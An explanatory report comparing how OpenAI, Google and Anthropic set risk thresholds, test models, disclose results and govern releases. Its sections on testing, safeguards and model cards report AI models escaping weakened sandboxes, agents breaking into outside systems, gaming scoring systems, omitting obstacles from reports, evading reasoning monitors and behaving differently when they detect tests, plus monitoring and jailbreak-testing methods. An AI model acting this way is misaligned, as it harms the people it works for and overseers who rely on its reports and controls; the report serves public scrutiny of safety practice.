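Google considers what other publicly available models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when it decides whether a release adds much risk. This is defensible, since a safeguard on one model prevents little harm if an equally capable model is available without it. But it also means the same test result can lead to weaker safeguards once a less careful competitor has caught up.

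### How much harm, and compared with what

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's other framework uses a threshold of 50 deaths, so a cyberattack that killed 200 people would exceed that threshold but fall below the Preparedness Framework's. Anthropic gives no number and uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems.

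OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the resulting risk is plausible, measurable, severe and new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion does not meet these criteria, so OpenAI handles it through usage rules and investigations. Google includes manipulation but describes its threshold as exploratory.

OpenAI argues that much of the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons is classified and that fissile material is hard to get. It therefore places nuclear weapons in a separate group of "Research Categories", for which it is still working out the threats and how to measure them. The group also includes a model's ability to act alone for long periods, copy itself, undermine safeguards or underperform on tests.

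The biological and chemical thresholds look similar but differ in whom the model helps and how much. OpenAI's High level covers meaningful help that would let a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. Anthropic's closest equivalent covers similar people, but they must be able to deploy the weapon as well as make or obtain it. Google's covers people with low to medium resources and depends on whether the model's help adds to the expected harm "at severe scale".

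A test showing that a model helps students with the laboratory steps is most directly relevant to OpenAI's threshold. Applying Google's threshold also requires estimating how many more attacks would follow and how bad they would be.

The companies compare these risks with a world with no advanced AI, or much weaker AI. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, Google's is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's, for novel weapons, is a world whose best models date from 2023. A fixed baseline is useful because a company that compared each new model only with the previous one could release a long series of small improvements without ever crossing a threshold.

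The thresholds for automated AI research differ in both wording and numbers. Suppose progress at a company became three times as fast because its models did much of the research. This would probably cross Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of the rate of progress, provided the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration. OpenAI's Critical level requires either progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months or a research agent that outperforms human scientists. Google's lower threshold gives no number, but a threefold increase would probably qualify as AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

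Anthropic also clarified in July that its threshold does not apply if overall progress holds steady, even when progress would have slowed sharply without AI. A company in that position could depend heavily on AI for its research and still be below the threshold.

### One risk in three frameworks: cyberattacks

OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) against many well-protected systems that society depends on. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on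 well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

Google has one critical level for cyber. A model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

Suppose a tester gives a model only a broad goal, and the model breaks into several well-defended systems using new methods and no human help.

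This result fits the Critical description in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires the company to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The top tier of OpenAI's May 2026 framework describes the same abilities in almost the same words but has no rule about halting development. Under it, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless it reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A company can therefore correctly give different answers about the same model, depending on which of its documents someone asks about.

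Google treats the result as strong evidence, but not as conclusive, because it must also judge whether attackers could use the model to cause more severe harm. If it decides they could, it must secure the model's weights to a level it considers adequate before developing the model further, and it needs a safety case and internal approval before releasing it externally. Google does not require the deployment safeguards for internal use or further training, so it could keep training the model and let its staff use it, while OpenAI would have to stop.

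Under Anthropic's policy, the result alone does not trigger anything. It could count as evidence toward the threshold on misaligned AI, which concerns autonomy and subterfuge, but that threshold also depends on how heavily people rely on the system and what sensitive assets it can reach. The policy has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic addresses legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents, which may contain one.

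The companies would also treat a weaker result differently. If the model could attack only reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, OpenAI would rate it High. OpenAI would then need safeguards against misuse before release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. At Google, the same result might only reach an "alert threshold", an early signal that leads to a closer assessment and a response plan.

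OpenAI has already had to apply its Critical level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It confirmed the Critical level in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. Some Astra training and testing continued because it met new, stricter security requirements, but a significant number of other Astra workloads stayed paused.

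This could be consistent with the framework if the new requirements count as the standard that OpenAI had to specify before continuing. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they do, because the framework's threshold tables do not define what a Critical standard would contain. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after finding that it could not rule out that level in Astra, it still described the update as future work.

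Anthropic, meanwhile, has extensive cyber safeguards without a cyber threshold in its policy. It runs a programme that gives approved security professionals access to its models with fewer automatic blocks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers, from defensive work such as analysing malicious software to tests of power grids and flight systems. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each:

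- Without access to the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt.
- On the tier for defenders, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded.
- On the tier for authorised attack simulations, they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 attempts.

These numbers are unusually informative for a company to publish because they measure what the model can do separately from what the safeguards allow. But the sample is small, and Anthropic ran the tests itself. The numbers also cover only the benchmark's own tasks. Determining whether an attacker could get a disguised request past the filters would require results from people who tried.

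The threshold would commit Anthropic in advance to particular safeguards at a particular level of capability. Without it, outsiders can see how strict the blocks are today, but the policy gives them no basis for objecting if the company loosens those blocks while the model stays just as capable.

### How the companies test

A capability test can easily underestimate what a model can do. The model may refuse a dangerous request that it could answer, or fail because the testers did not give it the right tools. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. The company treats the result as a lower bound on what others might later get the model to do.

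OpenAI starts with automated evaluations and sets score levels in advance that indicate a model may have crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it conducts "deep dives", which can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. The automated tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the idea through acquiring and producing the agent to releasing it, and include practical matters such as fixing problems in the laboratory.

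Google calls its main tests "early warning evaluations". It sets alert thresholds below its critical levels so that it will notice a model approaching a critical level before the next full assessment. After further training, it checks whether the model has changed enough to need new tests. Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers. To judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, it can also use evidence from its own work, because it reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into this than Google does.

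Anthropic relies less on tests specified in advance. Since 2024 it has instead required an argument, based on all available evidence, about a model's capabilities and risks. The part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, published in August, follows this approach. It makes eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low. It then discusses limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

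A fixed score is easy to check later, but a model can pass or fail for reasons unrelated to the danger. An argument can include evidence that no single score would capture, but outsiders have to work through all of it to dispute it, and the company decides what likelihood is sufficient. All three companies combine the two approaches to some degree. OpenAI and Google also use expert judgement to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, rather than applying test scores mechanically.

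A model that deliberately does badly on tests would undermine both approaches. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else by assuming the highest score the model could plausibly have achieved.

HAIP reports add some detail on testing by people outside the company. In its report for the OECD, OpenAI writes that the testers of GPT-4o spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, and that for several months before launch they had access to versions of the model from different stages of training. Early access lets testers see what a model does before all its safeguards are in place. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI does not commit to the same effort for later models. It will work with outside evaluators on capabilities if it decides that a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

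### Safeguards against users and against the model

OpenAI separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model, a distinction that also helps in reading other companies' lists of safeguards. A company can guard against malicious users by training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, or giving access only to people it trusts. It can address the risk of a misaligned model by showing that the model cannot cause the harm on its own, training it to behave well, supervising it, or cutting it off from the systems it would need to cause the harm.

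Google's safeguards against misuse include safety training, monitoring, checks on users, action against accounts, and rewards for people who find weaknesses. It also lists limits on what a model can access, monitoring, audits, and alignment training as safeguards against misaligned models. Anthropic uses classifiers that screen for dangerous content, access controls, and constant attempts to find jailbreaks, which are tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. These descriptions are so general that it is hard to tell the companies apart, so their results are better evidence.

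Anthropic has published one such result. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. The goal covered only the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company reached it on 6 October, almost three months early. It based this on a comparison between an automated system and the reward programmes it had run for its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have missed it, but Anthropic chose the comparison and judged the outcome itself. A method that beats hundreds of outside participants could also still miss jailbreaks that a hostile government would find.

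OpenAI has given the most detailed figures on misaligned models. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning.

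OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Committing that much computing power is a reason to take the claim seriously and to check later whether the company has kept doing so.

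These measures go well beyond the wording of either framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was training frontier models without live internet access, monitoring every internal use that involved tools, and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and then to the public. The company also had teams of its strongest models try to escape the training environment.

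The May 2026 framework listed isolated environments with restricted outbound access as a standard measure two months before the break-in. A listed safeguard is therefore a claim that the measure exists in some form, and readers need test results to judge how well it works.

### The security of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train away its refusals. Every safeguard against misuse therefore depends to some extent on keeping the weights secret.

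Google describes its security using a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which higher levels mean stronger protection. It recommends a security level it calls "2+" for models that reach its critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for models that can do the work of any of its AI research teams.

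Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Its measures include background checks, staff who specialise in insider risk, and simulated attacks. Google does not recommend stricter security for cyber. It accepts that states might well want to steal such a model, but argues that defenders could adapt after a theft, so the harm to innovation would probably outweigh the benefit. Because Google gives its reasoning, readers can challenge the assumption that defenders could adapt in time.

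Google follows RAND's goals and principles at each security level but not its list of concrete measures, so readers can tell which attackers Google aims to stop but not exactly how. Google may also accept a lower level, for instance if that level matches the security other developers apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

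OpenAI, by contrast, lists specific security measures but does not state a security level or which attackers the measures should stop. It encrypts weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, logs that access in detail and limits how fast anyone can use the interfaces to unreleased models. It also has general information security certifications and audits.

Anthropic promises to keep its protections at least as strong as its "ASL-3" standard. Since May 2025, the security part of that standard has excluded threats from sophisticated or state-controlled insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model. It also argued that, in the weapons scenarios behind the standard, the danger comes from many users getting past the safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than a theft.

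For models that automate research, Anthropic advises the industry to adopt far stricter controls that restrict even the chief executive. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious security research projects and a complete record of its critical AI development activities, which AI would search for threats.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic tightened security after its models broke into outside systems during tests. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company assigned 150 product engineers mainly to security work, began blocking outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and was reducing the number of human and automated accounts with access to model weights or customer data. The benefit of the last step depends on how many accounts still have access.

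All three companies hold back some of this information. OpenAI may shorten or remove published test results and descriptions of safeguards to protect safety or its intellectual property. Google aims to inform governments, subject to confidentiality, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to the public. Anthropic's main stated reasons for removing material from a Risk Report are legal duties, trade secrets, privacy, and the possibility that someone could use the information to cause harm.

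The last reason is a good one for withholding details such as how a filter works or which systems hold the weights, because an attacker could use them directly. It is much weaker for summary results. For example, the share of simulated attacks that succeeded last year would help outsiders judge a company's security without showing anyone how to get in.

A company can have both trade secrecy and public safety reasons to remove the same paragraph, so readers often cannot tell which one motivated the removal. Anthropic has committed to marking every removal in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many of the reasons will be very general. Marking a removal helps even when the reason is general, because readers know where something is missing and can ask about it.

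## Comparing what companies disclose about their models

Readers need a model's system card to learn how the model did on its tests. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that collects the cards of 28 models, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 28,000 words. Even a card that long can leave out things readers need, so it helps to look for the same items in each one: dangerous-capability results, test conditions, outside testers, known failures, training data and the date.

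### Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards from November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter cybersecurity and biology safeguards so that anyone can use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol eight days later.

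The main results appear in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and in two blog reviews by thezvi that quote the cards at length, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Below the threshold for novel weapons | High |
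| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the policy; Mythos found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws | Critical |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold | Astra High; Sol below High |
| Known failures | Used files or credentials outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work; less resistant to jailbreaks, which OpenAI only partly fixed by adjusting their refusals |
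| Signs of recognising tests | More than any other recent Claude model | Astra: more than GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings on weapons are probably compatible, although they seem to conflict. OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's first threshold both concern help with creating known threats, and Anthropic's recent models have already crossed that threshold. Neither company reports that its model has reached the next level. Their results on AI research are also compatible, because OpenAI's High level is the lower of its two levels.

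Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. The 3.1 per cent figure therefore does not estimate how often the model would break out in ordinary use. It is more useful for comparing models. Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox in 21 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39 per cent.

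This may be rapid improvement, but models may also behave better when they detect signs of a test, and the new models more often state that they might be being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Its assessment also draws on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside testing and research into the model's inner workings. OpenAI has a related problem. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

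Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives more examples of results that depend on the set-up. When Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model compared. To measure how well the model could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training.

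Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations in longer conversations, though it did better on biological weapons. A single-question test could miss this. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned in a 13 November paper that single prompts and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

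Anthropic says that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the 5.2 model before release. Naming outside testers is much more useful than a general statement about external testing, because readers can look for the testers' own publications.

Both companies disclose little about training data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists the training data, training methods, architecture and number of parameters as undisclosed. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, says the data includes public internet material, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate, a description that would fit almost any large language model.

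### Google, Meta and xAI

All three companies have published cards for 2026 models. Free Systems' collection includes cards for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash, three Meta models from August and September, and xAI's Grok 4.6. Kumari notes that Google reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities in its Gemini documentation. The distinction matters because a model that rarely produces abusive text can still be good at finding software flaws.

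Outside tests can suggest which failures to look for in these cards. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's figure comes from only 25 scenarios, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 50 percentage points is hard to dismiss. Readers of Google's or xAI's card could check whether the company found the same weakness.

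### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have put the same questions about disclosure to a larger group of companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of their index. It was published on 9 December 2025 and appears to be the latest.

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and release; and 36 concern how people use it and what the company does after release. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion.

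The companies then had a chance to respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into dealing with the researchers. Seven of the 13 companies wrote their own reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered public information with the help of an AI agent. Microsoft declined to take part and has no score.

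IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in any edition. The table shows results for five frontier developers.

| | Anthropic (Claude 4) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | Meta (Llama 4) | OpenAI (o3) | xAI (Grok 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 46 | 41 | 31 | 35 | 14 |
| Change from 2024 | −5 | −6 | −29 | −14 | Not scored in 2024 |
| Risk results published at release | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
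| Outside risk evaluators disclosed | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Effect of safeguards published | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Points for how it obtains data (of 12) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Points for what the data contains (of 5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These are 2025 models, so the table is a baseline for comparing newer cards. The companies differ most on risk, where Anthropic and OpenAI earned points for items that the other three did not disclose. On training data, Google and Meta did slightly better than Anthropic and OpenAI, though none of the five did well.

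The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41. The researchers also made the index harder, so the drop isn't entirely due to growing secrecy. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it must list those it specifically trained the model to have.

Part of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30 per cent in 2025.

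Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, with an average of 15 per cent of the available points. Usage data came next at 25 per cent, followed by computing power at 26, the model's impact at 29, how companies obtain data at 31 and risks at 32. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much of a good test result comes from questions the model has already seen.

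Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data, and that companies see their computing power as a competitive advantage. IBM nevertheless earned every point for data and computing power, so disclosure is possible. IBM probably risked less by disclosing this information, since it put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. The same figures for a leading frontier model would reveal far more to competitors.

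The index measures only disclosure. A point for reporting water use counts as much as a point for disclosing outside risk evaluators, so a high total does not mean a company manages risk well. Rankings such as the AI Safety Index are meant to assess the practices themselves.

### Late and missing cards

When a company publishes a model card late, people start using the model before outsiders can read its test results. Only four of the 13 companies in the index evaluated risks before release and published the results at release: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI.

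Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that it considered the first version an experimental release. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.

Both explanations depend on a label the company chose. The public could already use Google's "experimental" model. OpenAI's explanation also fits poorly with its White House commitment to report on significant new models more powerful than those available in July 2023. OpenAI could still argue that GPT-4.1 was not a significant release, since the commitments leave that judgement to the company.

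Practice since then has been better, at least at the two companies with the most detailed cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, the day the models were released. The company also published a card for Mythos Preview, which it offered only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, reports new results for updated versions of existing models, including tests of jailbreaks, hallucinations and deception.

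Google, Meta and xAI now have cards for recent models, but those cards may not have been published on time. The months in Free Systems' collection refer to the models, not the cards, so readers have to look up each card's publication date to check.

Companies also change cards after publication. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and recorded the correction in a changelog. The summary had described the alignment risk as "low", while the main text rated it "very low". Without the changelog, a reader with an old copy could mistake the correction for a new assessment.

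Developers can also publish supporting evidence after the system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 was public by 6 February, but Anthropic did not publish the accompanying Sabotage Risk Report until 10 February.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

A system card normally describes one model at its release. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its publicly available models together, along with any internal-only models that Anthropic decides could pose significantly more risk than the public ones. Anthropic introduced these reports in February 2026 and promises to publish one every three to six months.

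According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, both documents describe possible threats, test results and safeguards, but in a Risk Report Anthropic also assesses overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk its own models add to what would exist anyway. It also gives its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy those models. Anthropic could therefore report that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still explain why it went ahead.

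Reading a company's disclosures together can reveal changes in its risk ratings. In the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, Anthropic said it had previously assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk. Two months later, in the Opus 5.5 card, it wrote that its overall assessment "remains" that the risk is low, and referred readers to the August Risk Report. Because "remains" suggests no change, someone who read only the September card could easily miss that the rating had gone up a step since July.

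Risk Reports matter most for models that the public cannot use. On 24 November, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarised an Axios report based on interviews with OpenAI and Anthropic employees. The employees described unreleased models that outperform any released system in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control in internal tests, and said that some may never reach the public. A company that publishes cards only at release may never publish one for such a model.

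In early 2026, Williams and Freund found no other frontier developer that gave structured explanations of its decisions to proceed. OpenAI wrote about Astra before releasing it, but in separate posts that are harder to compare over time.

A Risk Report is still a self-report, and Anthropic must have an outsider review it only if the model meets a very high standard of capability and Anthropic itself considers the report significantly redacted. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework" in all other cases.

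### Labelling and watermarking

A HAIP report has a separate theme on how people can tell that they are dealing with AI or its output. The OECD found that most organisations in the first round disclosed this through user policies and product design. Larger firms were trying out watermarks, cryptographic signatures and content credentials (records of where a file came from), but few organisations had adopted them.

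People using an app can see its notice that a picture is AI-generated, but the notice is not attached to the picture if they post it elsewhere. A company that only shows notices can truthfully report that it labels AI content, so readers need to check whether the label is part of the file.

Google adds an invisible watermark called SynthID to images, audio, video and text from its models. OpenAI attaches signed metadata to the images its models generate, following the C2PA industry standard. Metadata can record a file's origin in detail, but it is lost if someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is harder to remove by accident, but nobody can find it without the right detector.

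Comparisons should also account for the type of product. Fable 5.2 accepts text and images but produces only text, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), so Anthropic should not be marked down for failing to watermark images from that model. Text is also harder to watermark than images because a user can reword it.

One indicator in the Transparency Index covers whether a company discloses how to detect content from its model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI earned all five points in that indicator's group, while DeepSeek earned none. A point on this indicator shows that the company disclosed a detection mechanism, but not how often the mechanism works. To show that, a company would have to report how much of its output carries a mark and how often its detector still finds the mark after someone crops or compresses the file.

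### Selective disclosure and the case for withholding

A company can mislead readers by choosing which results to publish, even if everything it says is true. Wan and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 companies published capability results, but four published risk results at release. Eight listed the safeguards they had added after the main stage of training, but only three published evidence of how well these worked. Companies have an incentive to report this way because a good capability score attracts customers, while a bad risk result could help someone sue.

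Gray Swan's results show how much the choice of test matters. Gemini 4 Argon resisted malicious instructions hidden in outside material better than any other model tested, with attacks succeeding 2.3 per cent of the time. If Google published only that figure and left out Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8 per cent on exploiting scoring systems, its disclosure would be accurate but incomplete. There is no evidence that Google has done this. Readers can check for omissions by comparing the tests in a model card with those in the company's previous card and asking about any that have disappeared.

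Reporting only whether a model passed or failed can also hide how close the result was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, a doubling of the pace of progress. A few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi argues that Anthropic could not be confident of its conclusion after that estimate. In Anthropic's defence, METR's figure refers to a later internal model, and 1.9 is below 2. But readers told only that the model was "below the threshold" would not know that an outside estimate came so close to it.

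In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic's card for that model describes a change to the company's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons as a clarification. A model used to reach the threshold if it could significantly help attackers. Now it must be able to replace scarce human expertise, which is harder. Anthropic calls the change a revision in its own policy.

Some of the reasons companies withhold information are good. Publishing the exact questions from a biological weapons test could help an attacker. The questions could also end up in the training data of later models, which would make the test useless. So it is reasonable that IBM was the only company in the index to publish enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

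Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security when they withhold other information. Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this much about their protections with little or no loss of security.

Companies withhold details of their training data mostly for commercial and legal reasons. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic names its web crawler and explains how websites can opt out, but treats its main datasets, its licensed sources and the size of its data as proprietary. Anthropic adds that naming licensed sources would not necessarily make its development more responsible. Disclosure could still help an author find out whether a company used their book, even if it did not improve safety. Anthropic also has a financial reason for caution, because it settled one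 copyright case for $1.5 billion.

None of these reasons applies to disclosing what result would count as crossing a threshold. In Anthropic's biology exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. thezvi agrees that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons but asks what higher number would have reached it. Anthropic could publish that number before the next test without revealing any dangerous biology.

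## Comparing governance and changes to commitments

A company that sets its own risk thresholds usually also judges whether a model has crossed one. A comparison of companies should therefore cover who within each company makes that judgement, who can overrule it, and how easily the company can change the thresholds.

### Who can delay or stop a release

The table lists the arrangements six companies describe. Anthropic's row is based on the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and OpenAI's is based on the April 2025 Preparedness Framework. The other rows draw mainly on frameworks from 2025, and later versions may assign the roles differently.

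| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts who draft the Risk Report, and colleagues who comment on it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose approval some Risk Reports need | A redacted Risk Report every 3–6 months, and system cards |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | Board, which has a Safety and Security Committee | System cards, with some results shortened or removed |
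| Google | Staff who test the model and plan the response | Internal councils | No further body named | Model cards |
| Meta | Researchers inside and outside the company | Senior managers | No further body named | Model cards |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend for or against release | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | No further body named | A yearly transparency report |
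| xAI | "Risk owners" whom xAI said it intended to appoint | Not specified | No further body named | Model cards |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, but the board can reverse that decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the board's safety committee would keep the power to require safeguards, up to halting a release. None of the other five companies describes as clear a veto. However, a system card normally shows only the outcome, so outsiders cannot tell whether the advisers objected or the committee intervened. OpenAI's rewrite of its framework may also change these roles.

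Google's February 2025 framework named three bodies that could approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold: Google DeepMind's councils on artificial general intelligence and on responsibility, and a compliance council for all of Google. A committee can be harder to pressure than one executive, but it also makes it harder to find out who was responsible. When Microsoft's staff recommend a release, they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and that the benefits outweigh it. Meta wrote only that senior decision-makers review the evidence.

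Anthropic describes its procedure in the most detail and assigns much of it to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approves decisions on development and deployment, interprets the policy, proposes changes to it and receives complaints of violations. The officer and the chief executive together decide whether a Risk Report is adequate and what follows from it. After they approve the report, it normally goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

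If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. This requirement is a sensible check on an argument that any company could use to excuse itself. But it also gives the two executives a mild incentive to conclude that the absolute risk is low, because a report that reaches that conclusion does not need the board's approval.

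Most organisations that file HAIP reports have nothing so specialised. In its analysis of the first round, the OECD found that many of them handle AI risks within their existing risk management systems. An established system already has staff, reporting lines and audits. But companies generally build these systems to protect themselves from losses, lawsuits and bad publicity, so a release that endangers the public but does the company little harm could get a low rating. A HAIP report that describes such a system is more informative if it also explains whether the people who rate the risk can delay a release.

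### Control of Anthropic after its stock market listing

Anthropic changed its ownership structure in the second half of 2026, before its shares began trading on 19 November. The primary source for the new arrangements is its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October.

Two special shares now carry most of the control of Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which has 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how to use that share. Ordinary shareholders have the remaining 49.9 per cent, so even together they cannot outvote the founders.

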